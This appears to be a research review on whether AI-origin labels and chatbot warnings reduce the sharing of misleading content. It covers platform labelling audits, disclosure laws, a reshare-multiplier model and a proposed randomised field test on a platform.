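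A drop of 0.42 points is 7% of the scale's range. Altay and Gilardi's "false" label on headlines lowered sharing intention by about 10% of the scale, and AI-origin labels on text lowered it by about 2%. Marking doubtful claims therefore seems to deter sharing more than disclosing AI use does, though the experiments differed in their topics and questions.

The explanation in the last row is the experiment's closest equivalent to a general warning, but it is a poor test of one because it paired the drawbacks of AI search with its benefits and with a claim that Google's design significantly reduces errors. It had no detectable effect overall, but it made people with less education more willing to share.

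Source links increased willingness to share by about the same amount whether all the links were valid or one was broken or irrelevant. A search company that added both a warning and links to an answer could see little net change in sharing.

The experiment also can't show whether highlighting improves sharing discernment. Highlighting made people less willing to share the inflation answer, which mistakenly listed policies for fighting deflation, but it also made them less willing to share the climate change answer.

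Warnings based on a model's own uncertainty could also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to score the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything left unmarked. This is the implied truth effect within a single answer. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because uncertainty measured by how much its answers vary is then lowest. The false claim would carry no warning, even if true claims around it did.

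Displayed confidence can change behaviour in unexpected ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations between parts of an answer led people to do fewer web searches and click fewer links, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, people who saw uncertain words highlighted were better at rejecting wrong advice but accepted correct advice less often (52% compared with 66%, not a significant difference). None of these three papers reports an effect on sharing.

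### Whether people stop noticing

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. If 5% of answers are wrong, a user who checks carefully will find no error 19 times out of 20, and will probably stop checking.

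The direct evidence for habituation is poor. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness" in a study of 52 people who rated short paragraphs with disclaimers in different positions. For paragraphs about AI, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it was at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that didn't exist, the question can't have measured very well whether they noticed one. The overall effect of placement was not significant.

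Memory is also an unreliable measure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8% of participants who saw an AI label before a chat remembered it afterwards, but so did 29.5% of those who had never seen one. If people who missed the label were equally likely to report it falsely, the proportion who really noticed it, *n*, satisfies

*n* + 0.295 × (1 − *n*) = 0.978,

so *n* is about 97%. Nearly everyone notices a label shown once, before the conversation starts.

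Fewer people notice a disclosure inside the conversation. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers, with a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored results. Of 60 participants shown the disclosure, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it and 29 did neither. They used the chatbot in a study, so they hadn't had months to get used to the disclosure. Its design and position must explain most of the misses.

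None of these experiments followed the same people for weeks, so they couldn't test habituation. A company could do so by starting to show the notice to randomly chosen new users at different times, then comparing people who had seen it for a day with those who had seen it for three months. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect that attention to the notice fades, and the effects measured in single sessions are probably the most that a notice that is always shown achieves.

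### What happens when an answer leaves the chatbot

People pass on chatbot answers by copying the text, posting a screenshot, sending a link to the conversation or working the answer into a document. A notice beside the chat window isn't copied along with the text. It appears in a screenshot only if the user leaves it in the frame, and on a linked page only if the company designed the page to show it. Someone who reads the answer in an email or a school essay may not know that AI wrote it or that it came with a warning.

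Of these routes, researchers have measured copying most directly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged people's actions as they planned a trip with a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

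However, logs of copying can miss most of the reuse. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people writing essays rarely pasted a chatbot's text, but 64% to 94% of those with access, depending on the condition, wrote essays with wording that overlapped with its answers. Some overlap would occur by chance when two texts cover the same topic. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which studied people who use chatbots to fill in paid surveys, some answers still looked AI-written after the researchers disabled pasting.

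People have publicly shared large numbers of chatbot answers as screenshots and links. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) extracted 507,714 interactions with ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analysed conversations that users had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT. These collections leave out every conversation that stayed private, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of answers people share.

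On X, the chatbot Grok replies publicly, so its answers can spread without anyone copying them. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that Grok's replies drew less engagement than human replies in the same threads, with an especially wide gap in the number of responses. This comparison provides no evidence about the effect of warnings, because Grok's replies differ from human ones in many other ways.

Researchers have recorded each of these routes in some form, but none of these studies compared reuse with and without a warning. A chatbot company could easily do this by hiding the notice from a random group of users and counting how often each group pressed the copy button or created a link. People sometimes copy answers only into their own notes, but they usually create a link to a conversation to share it with someone.

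The company could also test a warning written into the answer itself, like the reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment. People who read a copied answer would then see the warning too, unless the user had deleted it. Chatbots now give fewer warnings on medical questions, where false answers can be especially harmful. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the answers from 2025 models included a warning that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice.

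## AI labels on live platforms

Survey experiments suggest that a label that says only that a post was made with AI reduces people's intention to share it slightly, if at all. Platforms now label so many posts this way that companies could measure how real shares change. Published studies of live platforms mostly measure likes and views instead, and none isolates the effect of an AI label on shares of misleading AI content.

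### Engagement on TikTok

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) combined engagement data from TikTok with eight preregistered experiments. In an earlier working paper, *Made with AI* (2024), they explain that they compared responses to posts before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated content.

The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers. Posts with an AI disclosure got 7–8% fewer likes and 7% less "combined engagement", a measure that includes comments and shares.

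That combined figure is weak evidence about shares. If a post normally gets 80 comments and 20 shares, a 7% fall in the total means seven fewer actions. Sharing could be unchanged, if all seven are lost comments, or down 35%, if all seven are lost shares. The range is even wider if the total also includes likes.

The experiments help explain why engagement fell. Viewers felt less of a "parasocial connection", the one-sided emotional bond people form with creators they follow, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seems to take skill, such as Photoshop's neural filters. Concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI did not account for the fall in engagement.

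If this explanation is right, the 7% figure may not apply to misleading posts. Someone who sees the fake picture of Trump's arrest on an anonymous news page has no bond with its creator to lose. People also like a post partly to reward its creator, but they share it to benefit their friends or to make a point. Perceived effort may therefore matter less for shares than for likes.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, also studied engagement, but through online experiments rather than platform data. In two experiments, 325 and 371 people saw Instagram profiles whose content was labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Participants engaged less with both kinds of AI content, especially when it was emotional. Because this content was compared with content labelled as human-created, the results don't show what happens when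 a platform adds an AI label to a post that would otherwise have no label.

### Shares per view

Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, counted shares separately. The study used AI-related hashtags to collect 6,276 TikTok videos and 6,039 YouTube Shorts, then compared those that had an AI label with those that didn't.

| Measure | Labelled TikTok videos | Labelled YouTube Shorts |
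|---|---|---|
| Likes per view | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Comments per view | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Shares per view | No significant difference | Not reported |
| Views | Higher | Slightly higher |

Only the difference in TikTok views was large enough to count even as a small effect by the usual rule of thumb.

Shares per view is a good measure of sharing behaviour, but comparing labelled with unlabelled videos is a poor test of labels. Kuipers checked a sample by hand and found that 74 of 154 unlabelled TikTok videos should have had a label under TikTok's own rules, so the unlabelled group mixed undisclosed AI videos with videos that didn't need a label. On YouTube, 105 of 154 labelled videos didn't need their label.

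Viewers could also tell from hashtags in the caption, such as #aiart or #aigenerated, that the content was made with AI, so a label told them little they didn't already know. A label might have more effect on a realistic clip with no other sign of AI, but a search for AI hashtags would miss most of those clips.

### Who discloses AI use

Creators who label their posts differ from those who don't, and this alone can make labels look effective. Suppose a platform has 1,000 pieces of AI art and 1,000 deceptive AI clips, and the same number of people see each one. Viewers share the art 1% of the time and the clips 3% of the time, whether or not there is a label. Artists label 80% of their posts, and people who set out to deceive label 10% of theirs. The average sharing rate for labelled posts is

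(800 × 1% + 100 × 3%) / 900 ≈ 1.2%,

and for unlabelled posts it is

(200 × 1% + 900 × 3%) / 1,100 ≈ 2.6%.

Labelled posts get less than half as many shares per view, although in this example the label does nothing.

The bias can also go the other way. Creators who know and follow the disclosure rules may be professionals with large audiences, which might be why Kuipers found that labelled TikTok videos got more views.

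Carney and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing posts from before and after a rule change, because the rule prompts some creators who otherwise wouldn't disclose AI use to do so. But creators still decide whether to comply, and what they make with AI may change over the same months.

### How platforms rank AI content

A platform may also show AI content to fewer people. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. They matched 178,854 pairs of AI-made and human-made videos on factors such as topic and creator. The AI-made videos typically appeared on users' screens 59 fewer times over 31 days and stopped attracting new viewers about two days sooner. When creators uploaded more AI videos, the platform's algorithm gave new ones less exposure.

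Viewers' behaviour probably explains part of this. In matched comparisons, the share of users who watched long enough for the platform to count a view was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI-made videos. Recommendation systems learn from such signals. The study compared AI-made videos with human-made ones, so it doesn't show whether labelling a video made any difference.

Total share counts alone can't show whether a label caused a fall in shares. If the label makes people swipe away sooner, and the algorithm then shows the video to fewer people, the lost shares are an indirect effect of the label. But shares would fall even without a label if the algorithm showed AI videos less because people find them dull.

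Some platforms also have different policies for labelled and unlabelled posts. In February 2026 the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu announced that it would restrict the reach of AI-generated posts whose creators had not labelled them (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Labelled AI posts there could therefore get more shares than unlabelled ones even if every viewer ignored the label.

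Instagram removes or demotes some AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* examined the database where platforms must record their EU moderation decisions. Of Instagram's entries for synthetic media from January 2025 to September 2026, 99.97% were removals or demotions. The database has no filter for labelling decisions, so researchers can't use it to count how many of those posts also had an AI label, or to compare them with labelled posts that Instagram neither removed nor demoted.

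### Tests with random assignment

A platform could avoid these problems by hiding the AI label from a random group of people who see the same post. In *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, Deng and Qian (2026) registered a similar trial on Zhihu, a Chinese knowledge-sharing site. They planned to assign 1,000 users to five groups. One would see unlabelled human-written answers, one would see unlabelled AI-written answers, and three would see AI-written answers with different labels. Comparing unlabelled AI answers with those marked only "AI-generated" would isolate the label's effect.

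The registry lists no results. The trial measures clicks, likes, comments, saves and perceived credibility, but not shares, so it would not show whether AI labels reduce sharing. Deng and Qian also designed it to detect effects of 0.2 SD, about three times the rough survey estimate for the effect of a plain AI label on willingness to share images, so it could miss an effect as small as that estimate.

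*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a large randomised field experiment on virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products. Reactions to disclosure depended on people's previous experience with virtual influencers. When the AI was disclosed, people with that experience engaged more with highly realistic influencers than with less human-like ones. This is a reason not to expect all AI labels to have the same effect, but a character who advertises products is very different from a fabricated news event.

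Changes in the law could provide natural experiments. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, so researchers with data from Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) or Xiaohongshu could compare how often similar posts were shared before and after. No published study appears to have done this for misleading AI content. On X, the best evidence on reposts is about Community Notes, which usually correct a claim as well as identifying AI media.

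### How much misleading AI content has a label

Most misleading AI content has no label. The best measurement for Europe is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026 as part of the SIMODS project. The team collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers examined a random sample of 500 posts from each platform in each country.

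Posts with more views were more likely to be sampled, so the results describe what people saw rather than what users uploaded. AI-generated content made up 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Health was the most common subject, and some of the health videos showed AI avatars posing as doctors.

Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of the misleading AI-generated posts were visibly marked as synthetic, which leaves 83.5% without a label. If the same rate applied on TikTok, AI labels appeared on

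0.24 × 0.165 ≈ 4%

of the misleading posts in its sample. The other 96% were either AI-generated posts without a label or posts made without AI, which an AI label would never cover.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes on subjects such as war, floods and elections. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

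The two studies used different platforms, search terms and definitions, so the rise from 16.5% to 33% doesn't show that labelling doubled in a year. Science Feedback counted AI-generated posts that made false or misleading claims. The later audit counted realistic fakes whether or not the post made a false claim, including fakes made with other techniques, such as game footage. Both studies still found that most of the content people would want labelled had no label.

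### Why labels go missing

Many posts have no label because nobody disclosed the AI use. Kuipers found that creators had applied nearly all the AI labels on TikTok videos up to early 2025, while TikTok had labeled only 1.5% of videos itself. Platforms have since taken on more of the labeling. Carney and colleagues' results suggest that disclosing AI use reduces the number of likes creators get, which gives even honest creators a reason not to disclose it.

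X does not require creators to label AI content. Instagram requires labels on photorealistic video and realistic audio but not on still images, so someone who uploaded the arrest picture would not have to disclose that AI had made it.

When creators don't disclose that they used AI, platforms rely largely on signals that AI tools leave in the file. Some tools add a note to the metadata, the hidden information stored with a picture or video. Others add a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin, under the C2PA industry standard, or an invisible watermark in the image itself.

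The audit tested how well this works. In September 2026 the researchers made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files carried a signal that free checking tools could detect. The researchers uploaded the files and waited 24 hours to see whether each platform would label them:

| Platform | Labelled | Uploaded |
|---|---|---|
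| Instagram | 14 | 17 |
| TikTok | 10 | 17 |
| X | 7 | 17 |
| YouTube | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 36 (61%) | 59 |

Instagram and X labelled the test files from OpenAI's tools, but TikTok and YouTube didn't. The files contained several kinds of signal that provided enough information for a label, so TikTok and YouTube either didn't check for the signals or didn't act on them. An uploader who removed the signals would presumably avoid labels more often.

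Signals can also disappear without anyone trying to remove them. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original metadata was gone, though Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise some files. Only TikTok consistently added its own signal to files it had labelled. If someone saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore be unable to identify it easily as AI-generated.

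Few people will see some AI labels. Instagram and YouTube put some only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. TikTok shows its official label on the video, but it also accepts a hashtag or a line in the caption as disclosure. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found such disclosures buried in long lists of hashtags. A study that counts posts with these hard-to-see disclosures as labelled will underestimate how much a visible label affects viewers.

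### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to build machine-readable marks into its output, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so the law may not require an ordinary user who makes and posts the arrest picture to label it.

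The AI Act doesn't require platforms to label what their users post. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one optional measure. EU guidelines for elections also recommend that labels stay attached when users reshare a post.

China's rules are broader. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, describe China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space. Visible and hidden labels became compulsory in September 2025, according to Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires*. Dou reports that by February 2026 regulators had investigated more than 13,420 accounts for misleading people with unlabelled AI content and had removed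 over 543,000 items.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large AI providers, from 2 August 2026, to embed hidden information about a file's origin and offer users a visible label. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users any origin information a file carries and must not knowingly strip it out, which should reduce the loss of metadata.

These labelling duties aim to inform people about how content was made, and none sets a target for reducing shares. The Digital Services Act comes closest because it presents labels as a way to reduce harm, but a platform could follow its advice on marking deepfakes and people might still share them just as often. Chinese regulators and Xiaohongshu limit the spread of AI content by removing or restricting unlabelled posts, so a misleading video may reach more people if its creator discloses that AI made it.

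## From a survey effect to an estimate of spread

Without a trial that measures how AI labels affect spread, an estimate has to start from a survey effect and add assumptions about real behaviour, delay and coverage. A simple model of resharing shows how these combine and which matter most.

### A model of resharing

Suppose someone posts the fake picture of Trump's arrest. The people who see it directly from that post provide the starting views. Some of them share it, their friends see it, and some of those friends share it in turn. The model needs two numbers:

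- *k* is the average number of new views that each share brings.
- *s* is the probability that a view leads to a share.

Their product, *R* = *k* × *s*, is the average number of new views that each view leads to. It works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. One starting view leads to *R* views in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the total number of views per starting view is

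1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

This total is the multiplier. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, which can't happen on a real platform because the number of users is finite.

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, used the same formula to predict retweets, with the average number of followers in place of *k*. They adjusted it for fading interest and for followers who see the same tweet twice. With one hour of data on a tweet, they predicted its final retweet count with a median error of 15%.

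The model can describe both true and false posts. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) found that false news on Twitter produces larger chains of retweets than true news, but that chains of the same size look almost alike whether the news is true or false. True and false news seem to differ mainly in how readily people pass them on, which the model represents as a difference in *s*.

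### A worked example

In this illustrative example, each share brings 50 new views and 1.6% of views lead to a share, so *R* is 50 × 0.016 = 0.8 and the multiplier is 5. The label reduces sharing by 25% in a survey, roughly the effect of fact-check labels in Martel and Rand's experiments.

| Assumption | Views per starting view | Fall in views |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 5 | – |
| The full 25% carries over to real sharing (*R* = 0.6) | 2.5 | 50% |
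| Half of it carries over (*R* = 0.7) | 3.33 | 33% |
| The label also arrives after half the views | 4.17 | 17% |
| Only 17% of such items get the label | 4.86 on average | 3% |

Nobody has measured how much of a label's effect in surveys carries over to real sharing. The assumption that half of it does is a guess, in line with some experiments on health behaviour. The 17% figure is close to the proportion of misleading AI-generated posts that carried a visible label in Science Feedback's European sample.

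In the third row, people share 12.5% less often but views fall by 33%, because each prevented share also prevents the reshares that would have followed it. Delay then halves the effect, and low coverage removes most of what is left. The last row also assumes that labelled items would have been as popular as the rest without the labels. If people who disclose their AI use tend to post things that few others share, the overall fall would be smaller than 3%.

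If the platform added the label at upload, as it often can with an AI-origin label, the overall fall would be nearly 6%.

The effect of a delay depends on the platform. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite estimates that a typical post gets half its engagement within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and nearly nine days on YouTube. Viral posts keep spreading for longer, but a label that takes a day would still miss most of the spread on Twitter and might precede most of it on YouTube. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook took nearly a week to start removing older posts. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimate that these removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' predicted engagement. A label added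 that late could hardly have prevented more, since it leaves the post up.

### How much the answer depends on *R*

If people share a fraction *c* less often, views fall by

*Rc* / (1 − *R* + *Rc*).

For the 12.5% reduction in the example, this gives:

| *R* | Views per starting view | Fall in views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% |

The first two values of *R* are estimates from Schneider and Rizoiu, who fitted a similar model to tweets from late 2022. They found a median of 0.75 for the hashtag #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst and a variant of it. Views fall by more than sharing does only when *R* is above about 0.53. They fall by less for #americafirst because most people who saw a post would have seen it without any resharing.

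Total shares fall by more than total views, because there are fewer views and each is less likely to lead to a share. In the worked example, views fall by 33% and shares by 42%. Two estimates of spread are therefore directly comparable only if both count views or both count shares.

A more detailed model gives similar results for small effects. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted this model to about 10.5 million Twitter posts on misleading stories about the 2020 US election, then simulated the effect of people sharing less. The last column shows the simple model's result for total shares with *R* set to 0.7, the value that best matches the first two rows.

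| Reduction in individual sharing | Fall in posts, Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Fall in shares, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2% | 15% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 27% |
| 20% | 40.3% | 45% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 69% |

The simple model overstates the benefit of large reductions. One likely reason is that the detailed model includes some posting that doesn't depend on earlier posts. The agreement in the first two rows is only modest support for magnification, because both columns come from models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulations reproduce the number of posts people made, but nobody has tested the simulations' predictions about interventions on a live platform.

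### Why an effect in SD units is not enough

The model requires the proportion by which *s* falls. Most experiments on AI labels instead report a change in average willingness to share, often in standard deviations. Converting that into a change in *s* requires knowing how often people share such posts to begin with.

The same survey effect can imply a larger relative fall in sharing when fewer people would share the post without a label. The rough pooled estimate for a plain AI-origin label on images was −0.06 SD. Suppose that willingness to share follows a bell curve, that people share a post when their willingness passes a fixed threshold, and that the label lowers everyone's willingness by 0.06 SD. If 30% of people would share the post without a label, about 28% would share it with one, a relative fall of 7%. If only 1.6% would share it without a label, about 1.4% would share it with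 one, a relative fall of 14%.

Even with a baseline rate, the calculation assumes that the label affects everyone equally, rather than mainly affecting people who would never have shared the post.

Percentages calculated from rating scales have a similar problem. A fall from 2.4 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 looks like an 8% reduction. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the same change would be a fall from 1.4 to 1.2, or 14%. A percentage from a yes-or-no question doesn't depend on the numbering, so it is a better starting point for the model. It still needs to be reduced to account for the difference between what people say they would share and what they actually share.

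### Where the model fails

#### A few accounts do most of the sharing

The model treats everyone as average, but a small number of people share most of the false news. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, tracked 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election campaign. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. Most of these "supersharers" seem to have been real people who spent a lot of time retweeting by hand. About 5% of the voters in the study followed at least one of them.

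A survey of 2,000 people drawn from the same population would include about six supersharers, so we can learn almost nothing from its average about how they respond to labels. Suppose supersharers account for 80% of *R* in the worked example, or 0.64 out of 0.8. If a label cuts everyone else's sharing by 25% but doesn't affect supersharers, *R* falls to 0.76 and views fall by 17%, compared with 50% if everyone responds. If the label cuts only supersharers' sharing by 25%, views fall by 44%, but the survey would find almost no effect.

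Spread also depends on whose posts get reshared. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) found that many accounts on Twitter and Facebook posted links to low-credibility sites, but a small group of influential accounts got most of the reshares. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most prolific spreaders include political pundits with large followings, low-credibility news outlets and influencers. Some of them presumably earn money or political support from what they post, so a label may deter them less than it would a typical survey participant.

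#### Ranking systems supply many of the views

On TikTok and other feeds that recommend posts from strangers, many views don't come from shares. If the recommendation system would have supplied those views without any shares, they count as starting views and *R* is lower than the share counts suggest. If the system promotes posts because people share them, each share brings extra views and *k* is higher. In that case, *k* depends on an algorithm that the platform can change at any time.

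Community Notes allow a rough check of the multiplier. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but later views by only 13.5%, so reposts per view fell by about 38%. In the model, these figures imply an *R* of only about 0.3. At that value, the 12.5% reduction in sharing from the worked example would lower views by just 5%. The calculation applies one *R* to thousands of very different posts, but it suggests that the multiplier is not always as large as 5.

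#### *R* changes as a post spreads

Interest in a post fades, and later shares increasingly reach people who have already seen it, so *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) proposes this kind of model for the first stages of a chain on Twitter. But the model is least reliable for the posts people worry about most, because a viral post can have an *R* above 1 in those stages, and the formula then gives no finite answer. If a label reduced *R* from 1.1 to 0.96, for example, the chain would die out instead of growing, but the model can't express that change as a percentage.

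#### People find other routes

Someone put off by a label may send a screenshot instead, or post the picture on another platform. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* followed Trump's messages from November 2020 to January 2021. When Twitter blocked people from retweeting a message, its spread on Twitter stopped, but public pages and groups on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit posted those messages more often than ones that Twitter had only labelled or left alone. Twitter may have blocked the messages that were most likely to spread anyway, so this doesn't show that blocking caused the extra posts. A label leaves the share button working, so it gives people less reason than a block does to find another way to share the message.

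### A field test

A platform could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. It would need to identify AI-generated posts at upload and test at least two labels: a plain AI-origin label, and the same label with a warning that the content could mislead people. Posts in every test group should follow the same ranking and demotion rules.

#### What to randomise

Researchers can measure *s* by showing the label to a random half of the people who see a post and comparing how often each half shares it. This can't measure the label's effect on spread, because the two halves pass the post to each other. A share prevented in one half also means fewer views in the other, so comparing their total views would miss part of the effect.

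The platform should therefore randomise posts first and viewers second. For each label, it would divide posts into three groups and show the label to nobody, to a random half of viewers, or to everyone. Near-identical copies of a picture must go into the same group. This allows three comparisons:

- Viewers with and without the label on the same post show the effect on *s*.
- Posts with the label for everyone and posts with it for nobody show the effect on total spread.
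- Viewers without the label in the half-and-half group and viewers of posts with no label show whether labels also affect people who never see them, for example because a friend mentions the label in a comment.

Labels on some posts could also make people trust unlabeled posts more, as in the experiments on implied truth. To detect this, the platform could turn labels on or off for whole communities whose members mostly share with one another, such as regions or language groups. There are far fewer communities than posts, so this part of the test would be less precise.

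Withholding labels may be unlawful in some places, and some people would object to leaving a dangerous post unlabelled for research. In those cases the platform could compare a small label with a prominent one, or leave the most harmful posts out of the study.

#### Which shares to log

The main outcome should be completed shares per view, including private messages and copied links. Pressing the share button shouldn't count as a share, for the same reason that cancel rates mislead. The platform should record quote posts separately, since some people quote a fake picture to debunk it. It should also search for re-uploaded copies, because otherwise a label that only leads people to post screenshots instead of sharing the original will look like a success.

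To estimate *k*, the platform has to know which share led to which view. Outside researchers usually can't see this. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) shows that reconstructing the likely path of each post on Twitter and Bluesky changes which users look influential. A platform could attach a unique code to every share and record which code led to each later view. *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen people information about a new product, then used voucher codes in this way.

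#### How to count true items

Fact-checkers should rate a random sample of the AI-generated posts without knowing which group each post is in. If they rated only viral posts, the labels could affect which posts they examined. They need at least three categories: misleading posts, accurate posts, and posts that make no factual claim, such as AI art. The results should give the number of shares prevented per million views in each category, so that readers can weigh the prevented shares of misleading posts against those of harmless posts.

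Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the Facebook trial of accuracy prompts. Among recent sharers of misinformation, prompts reduced the number of misinformation posts shared in the next hour by about 2.9% and the number of other posts by 0.6%. The 0.6% reduction was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two reductions was.

#### How large a sample it needs

Sharing a misleading post is rare, so the test must be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

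16 × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

people, where *p* is the proportion who would share without a label and *r* is the relative reduction. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that, without a prompt, about 0.21% of all users in the trial shared a flagged post within the hour, compared with about 2.2% of recent sharers.

| People in the test | Per group, to detect a 12.5% reduction | Per group, to detect a 3% reduction |
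|---|---|---|
| All users (0.21% share) | 490,000 | 8.4 million |
| Recent sharers (2.2% share) | 46,000 | 790,000 |

Recruiting extra people who have recently shared misinformation makes the test much cheaper and is the only practical way to include enough supersharers to analyse separately. The platform would then have to weight the results to represent all its users. The test should also count each person's shares, because a yes-or-no outcome would miss supersharers who cut back without stopping.

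For total spread, the sample size is the number of posts, because even millions of views of one post form a single chain. If the standard deviation of views per post is five times the average, an invented but plausible figure for such uneven data, the test needs about 3,600 posts per group to detect a 33% fall in views and about 14,000 to detect a 17% fall. TikTok counted 32.5 million EU videos with its AI label in six months, so large platforms have enough AI-generated posts for such a test. Getting fact-checkers to find that many misleading ones would be harder.
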